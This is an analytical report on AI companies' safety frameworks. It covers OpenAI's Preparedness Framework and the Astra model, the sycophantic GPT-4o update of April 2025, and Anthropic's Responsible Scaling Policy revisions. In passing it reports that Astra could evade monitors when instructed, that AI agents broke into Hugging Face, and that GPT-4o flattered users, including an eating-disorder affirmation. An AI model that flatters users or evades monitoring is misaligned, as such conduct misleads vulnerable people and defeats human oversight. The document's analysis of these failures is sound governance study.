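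OpenAI could also argue that the halt clause never applied, because it didn't formally classify Astra as Critical until the safeguards were ready. That reading would make the clause nearly useless, since a company could avoid any halt by delaying the classification. OpenAI didn't rely on this argument in August, and it started tightening security before it was sure Astra was Critical.

Even the lenient reading took OpenAI time and money. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and now monitors far more of its models' work. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could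 sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would have been too low, so applying the word "sufficiently" was a matter of judgement.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The 2025 framework also promised a review at least once a year, but only to "potentially update" the text, so OpenAI could keep that promise without revising the framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised a revision, but when it classified Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to release.

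### Does the framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. The paper classifies passages about the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. In these terms, a fence discourages people from crossing a field, while a high wall refuses to let them. The paper also compares the dangers OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

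They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests tests for a small minority of the risks and demands none.
- It encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models.

The study's third and most useful finding is that the chief executive can reject the advisers' recommendations or bypass them, as was also true in 2023. A month after the study appeared, OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware strengthened the safety committee's powers, so the study describes the balance of power before that change.

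The claim that the framework demands nothing is weaker. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no written policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. They also classify one passage as refusing to let the advisers block the chief executive. In their scheme, only refusals and demands are impossible to work around, so a document that can refuse something should also be able to demand something.

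The second finding rests on OpenAI's explanation that it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because it hadn't used them in practice. Removing a label allows such releases but hardly encourages them, and the 2023 version already permitted models graded "medium". The researchers also cite a 2024 announcement to say that Altman co-leads the safety committee, although he had left the committee a year before their study. They don't report whether a second person would have classified the passages the same way.

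### How OpenAI's rules compare with other companies'

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 companies using 65 criteria. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept.

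A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covers the subject. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the result. The criteria carry different weights within each of four areas, and the areas count equally. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% in the four areas, for an average of about 33%.

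| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of 12 | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring rule for each criterion from any of the 12. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind scored 20%. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little because the scoring involves so much judgement. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This is a reason for caution about G42's score.

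A low score means that outsiders have little to hold a company to, but the company isn't necessarily careless, because it may do more than it publishes. A company with a high score may still have poor rules or fail to follow them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

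Nobody was monitoring the AI agents that broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had underestimated what they could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The framework leaves OpenAI to forecast which models need attention during development, and a score based on its text can't measure whether those forecasts are accurate.

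The framework's wording may matter more in future, because a California law now allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a breach. The fines give companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

### Twenty percent of what?

An exact number can be as ambiguous as a word like "meaningful". In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

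Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by then and would have 1,000 a year by 2027. The promise could mean 20 units in total (5 a year), or it could mean 20 units every year, which would be only 2% of its computing power by 2027. Employees who overlooked "to date" might have expected 200 units in 2027. "Secured" is also unclear, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

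Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If these accounts are right, the team received too little on any normal reading of the promise, and the ambiguous wording mainly made the shortfall harder to prove. The promise covered four years, but OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

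Another 20% figure caused confusion in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work uses a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring uses 5% of the total, rather than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin described.

### What became of the safety teams

OpenAI has closed several safety teams, starting with Superalignment. In October 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and in early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team. In July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

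The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) includes both accounts. In both, senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these leaders report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

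The reorganisation could help if it brings safety staff closer to the people who build the models, which the NASA investigators thought important. It could also leave nobody responsible for noticing a danger that falls between two subjects. In 2023 OpenAI gave that job to the Preparedness team, which had to look for unknown risks and send a monthly report to the advisers, the chief executive and the board. The 2025 version of the framework doesn't assign any duties to a Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI can now disband the team without breaking its own rules, which it couldn't have done in 2023.

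## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025: which measure counts

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, so it doesn't apply to most of what ChatGPT does every day. In April 2025, the month OpenAI revised the framework, the company updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users too much, which OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged. OpenAI's reviewers had conflicting evidence about whether the update was an improvement, and the company went with the quantitative evidence.

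AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through answers that please the person rating them but are no better. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT gave the silly reply that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

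### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

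OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this first explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a much fuller explanation on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The second account explains what probably made the model flattering. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

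An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If approval makes up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so training can produce a flattering model even if the developers don't want one.

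### What the launch checks found

OpenAI used four main kinds of checks before releasing an update like this one. The table is based on its second account.

| Check | What it found | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests: fixed sets of problems in maths, coding, conversation and so on | Generally good results | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Safety tests, which can block a launch | No reported obstacle | They mostly covered malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health |
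| A/B tests: a small number of real users try the new version | Users seemed to like it | They measured approval and use, which flattery can increase |
| Hands-on testing by experts, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | The testers had no figure to support their unease |

None of the launch checks measured flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but hadn't made that work part of the launch process.

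The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Framing the decision this way put the burden of proof on the testers, much as NASA's managers had put it on the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing. A manager could compare approval rates for two versions, but nobody could tell from the testers' phrase "slightly off" how serious the problem was, or how large a gain in approval would make up for it.

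### What staff told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The article adds three things to OpenAI's accounts.

OpenAI narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful, and A/B tests favoured one that staff called HH. OpenAI said it launched the update because users liked it. Four unnamed employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to HH daily.

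The unnamed staff also describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. According to OpenAI, hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. The Times describes HH as too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the staff are right, the people who chose HH could have known exactly what was wrong with it. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a formal flag, since OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

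The third addition doesn't rely on an anonymous source. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. An older version would have been less flattering, but according to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. This choice is harder to blame on missing tests, because OpenAI already knew about the flattery and, having to rank two goals, kept the more capable model.

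### When approval stands in for benefit

OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to "reflect our mission" and to be useful and supportive. Nobody can directly measure how much a conversation benefits someone, but it is much easier to count whether they pressed thumbs-up or came back the next day, so those figures get used as a measure of benefit. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

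People often return to a product because it is useful, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people may also return because a chatbot flatters them or because they have become dependent on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does show that increased use doesn't necessarily mean improved wellbeing.

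Small A/B tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the update made all seven worse, average approval would hardly change. If they enjoyed the flattery and came back every day, they would improve the update's results.

Chun and Rainey linked reliance on workload or subjective indicators to worse ratings of federal agencies. Return visits resemble a workload indicator, while the testers' unease was subjective. The agency measure counts both against an organisation, so a lab can't use it to decide which to believe when they disagree. In April the testers' unease was justified, but that is only one case, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If that happens often, ignoring them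 this time was a more understandable mistake.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking how often people used it was controversial when OpenAI began doing so in early 2023. He recalled colleagues asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" At the time, researchers judged their work by how impressive its demonstrations were, which, like usage, doesn't measure public benefit. OpenAI therefore replaced one stand-in for public benefit with another. Usage also tracks revenue, which gives managers a financial reason to trust it.

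Some people would reject the distinction between approval and benefit. When OpenAI staff argued in 2020 about Replika, an app for creating AI friends, some thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. On that view, a person who prefers a flattering chatbot benefits from having one. The argument is serious for informed adults but weaker for children and people losing touch with reality. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" doesn't settle whether OpenAI should give people what they want or what is good for them.

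### Was it just a gap in the tests?

OpenAI's account supports a more ordinary explanation: it lacked a test, noticed the problem within days, withdrew the update and improved its process. The programmer Simon Willison took a similar view. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI promised several changes:

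- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch. This applies even if the evidence is indirect or rests on staff's judgement, and even if A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

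These changes look like adaptation, because new evidence prompted them and they tighten the conditions for a launch at some commercial cost. The first change is the most important because it would have allowed the testers' doubts to stop HH. But OpenAI didn't specify how strong such doubts must be or who can insist on them, so managers who want to launch can still decide that "slightly off" isn't enough to stop them. The rules also give outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI follows them.

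The lack of a sycophancy test helps explain how the update got through, but not why OpenAI had no such test. Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to the Times. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that these emails had alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, had worried about vulnerable users since 2020 and told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had tests for the dangers it had decided to prioritise, and it has acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice wasn't yet a primary focus.

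### Later models and a new usage target

GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. That October, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

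These tests measure flattery only indirectly, because a model could respond well to a suicidal user and still praise a terrible business plan. In OpenAI's own figures, 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and another 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures can't show how much GPT-5 helped, because OpenAI took the sample after releasing the model and hadn't been searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring.

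A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations provides a cruder measure. It found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida later cited the analysis in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The ratio would be evidence of flattery only if many of those users should have been told "no".

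Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The Times attributes this to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The memo shows that a count of users was still an official goal six months after OpenAI had drawn the wrong conclusion from a similar figure, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to count any increase as a success. The target doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to flattery, because the company could also meet it by making ChatGPT more useful.

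### The lawsuits

Courts may have to judge harms that OpenAI's measures missed. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before his death, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The company acknowledged afterward that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

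A San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 by 1 December. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. They therefore concern much more than the April update, which was available for less than a week.

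State governments have used consumer protection law instead. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, calls sycophancy a "design feature" and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

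Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states also treat the flattery as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's published accounts show that it trained the model on user approval and released it despite doubts, but they describe the flattery as unintended and don't support the claim that the company meant to manipulate users. Internal records of why managers chose HH, and what they knew about users returning to it, would be better evidence of intent.

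In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument fits the flattery cases less well, because they concern how OpenAI designed the product as well as what one user intended.

OpenAI responded to the eight states by pointing to its safeguards for teenagers and saying that teens spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average can hide the users most at risk. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day and one spends five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes. To answer the states' concern, OpenAI would need to publish how many teenagers use ChatGPT for hours a day and what happens to them.

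## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its pauses, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery until users complained about it, whereas Anthropic started with more precise rules for the dangers it worried about most. In September 2023 it published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set fixed testing intervals and promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise and began to rely more on its own judgement. Over the next nine months, it held back one model and delayed training another, although no written threshold required either step.

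### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Models with more dangerous capabilities belonged to higher levels, and each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

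A promise like this means managers can no longer use several arguments. In the pathogen case from the opening chapter, someone who wanted to release the model could not have justified it by citing the patients it would help or the rival's launch. They would have had to show that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. People could still argue about what was "acceptable", but the order of priority was clear.

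Anthropic also had to test its models every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that the company would get a warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of these rules:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the test tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
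- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing techniques matter more, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. The lapses also show an advantage of precise rules, since nobody could have caught Anthropic running three days late if it had only promised to test "regularly".

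Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

### Nine versions in three years

The table summarises Anthropic's notes on each version. The last row comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a researcher at the evaluator METR.

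| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels, required safeguards and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months; clarifies several rules |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that security must guard against |
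| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds safety roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and confirms that Anthropic is free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
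| Not numbered here | July 2026 | Counts expected as well as observed acceleration of AI research |

Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, but the change narrowed Anthropic's third-level security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. It is unclear whether the old footnote would have delayed the launch, but narrowing the requirement just before it applied invites suspicion.

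### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite of the policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

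Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers differ most from its own plans when the dangers are greatest. If a model could help experts create a weapon far deadlier than Covid-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For AI that greatly accelerates research, it writes that it can't guarantee safety on its own.

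The rewrite also removed the requirement that the company keep the risk from its models below a fixed level. Now its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This increases priority ambiguity, because the manager who wants to release the pathogen model can again cite the patients and the rival as reasons to do so.

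Anthropic sets itself safety goals in a separate roadmap. These are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to verify, but they measure activity, and launching a security project doesn't show that anyone has made the model harder to steal.

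### The case for giving up a lone pause

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. He points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

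Critics reply that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise in 2023 if it had meant one. Some recall employees saying that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on rivals. A right to revise a rule also differs from a condition within it, because a company has to revise a rule openly and defend the change, whereas a condition lets it carry on without changing the rule.

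In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic is replacing hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments". He still credits the company for saying so, since openly abandoning a promise is more honest than quietly breaking it later.

Roger Dearnaley illustrates the collective action argument with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and a rival takes over, that chance falls by 20 percentage points, so stopping alone would be a mistake.

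The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals. If three labs each think they are the one with the 80% chance, none of them will stop, and at least two of them are probably wrong. Outsiders can't check such a belief the way they could check whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the promised safeguards existed.

### How to measure AI that speeds up AI research

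The hardest threshold to apply concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which could make every other danger arrive sooner than a lab expects. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which partly met the requirements that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold.

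According to METR's updated review, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had become too good for the existing tests to be informative. If 15% of all the researchers thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 7% of the time (0.85¹⁶ ≈ 0.07). METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

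Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of model improvement or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of model improvement.

The choice makes a large difference, as Cotra's reasoning shows:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
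2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour, and Cotra's range becomes four to nine.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times the labour.

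Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before its models started improving twice as fast. The original wording fits Anthropic's interpretation better, so this looks like a genuine clarification, but Anthropic also chose the interpretation that makes the threshold take longer to reach.

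In July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition again. According to Cotra, a model now meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Counting expected progress makes the threshold easier to meet, but using the fastest earlier rate instead of an average makes it harder.

### Six verdicts on one acceleration

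Between August and November, people who were looking at overlapping evidence reached different conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

| Source | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the same report | Best estimate just under 2, but exceeding it "seems plausible" |
| Anthropic's first share-sale filing, early November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
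| METR's review, 5 November | The models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it already |
| Cotra, 6 November | It looks as if Anthropic has already crossed it |
| Anthropic's amended filing, 10 November | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) is the source for the wording of the two August reports. The public sentence wasn't false, since the private report said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public report therefore understated how close Anthropic was to the line. METR still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*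 (2026).

METR then made its own estimate for October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. News reports left out much of this uncertainty. WTXL's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the pace as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

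With a range that wide, nobody can tell from the measurements alone which side of 2 Anthropic is on. The answer also depends on how one applies the definition:

- METR notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Suppose its models improved by 10 points a year in that period, by 12 in its best earlier period, and by 20 now. Progress has doubled compared with the slow period but is only 1.67 times the best one, which is what the July definition uses.
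- METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, so AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. A strict reader could say that AI hasn't doubled the pace. But the July definition only requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and 80% is surely enough for that.
- Someone who counts only observed progress can wait for better data. Someone who counts expected progress need only believe that the trend will continue.

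Anthropic used the last of these in its filing of 10 November, where it said it had met the threshold based on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Relying on expectations is cautious in one way, since a warning should come before the danger. It also let the company accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Anthropic changed "may imminently meet" to "met" within days of METR's report and shortly before its shares began trading. METR's findings may have prompted the change, as may the legal duty not to mislead investors.

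Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. In version 3.0 it leads to security research, logging of all critical development work, assessments of the models' behaviour, tougher internal attempts to break the safeguards, and a Risk Report that at least one independent expert reviews. These measures are worthwhile, but much more would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2 if Anthropic had promised to pause. A company that has made that promise has a strong reason to find that it hasn't crossed the threshold, especially when the evidence is a staff survey. The milder consequences in version 3.0 may have made it easier for Anthropic to say that it had crossed the threshold.

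### What outsiders could check

The terms of outside review improved during 2026. METR's October review of another part of the August report relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions. For the research on acceleration, METR saw training data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact confidential material, but METR could tell readers where this affected its findings.

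METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The benchmark results are public, so others can debate whether progress has doubled, but according to Cotra, METR's reasoning that AI was the main cause has not been made public. Outsiders can therefore check one of the threshold's two conditions but have to trust METR on the other. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

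Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, gave the same reason, added that the details were commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are credible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous and would give away a commercial advantage. Because the same redactions serve both purposes, outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have hidden for safety alone.

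Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would solve part of the problem because legislators don't compete with Anthropic, but they would need experts to interpret the report.

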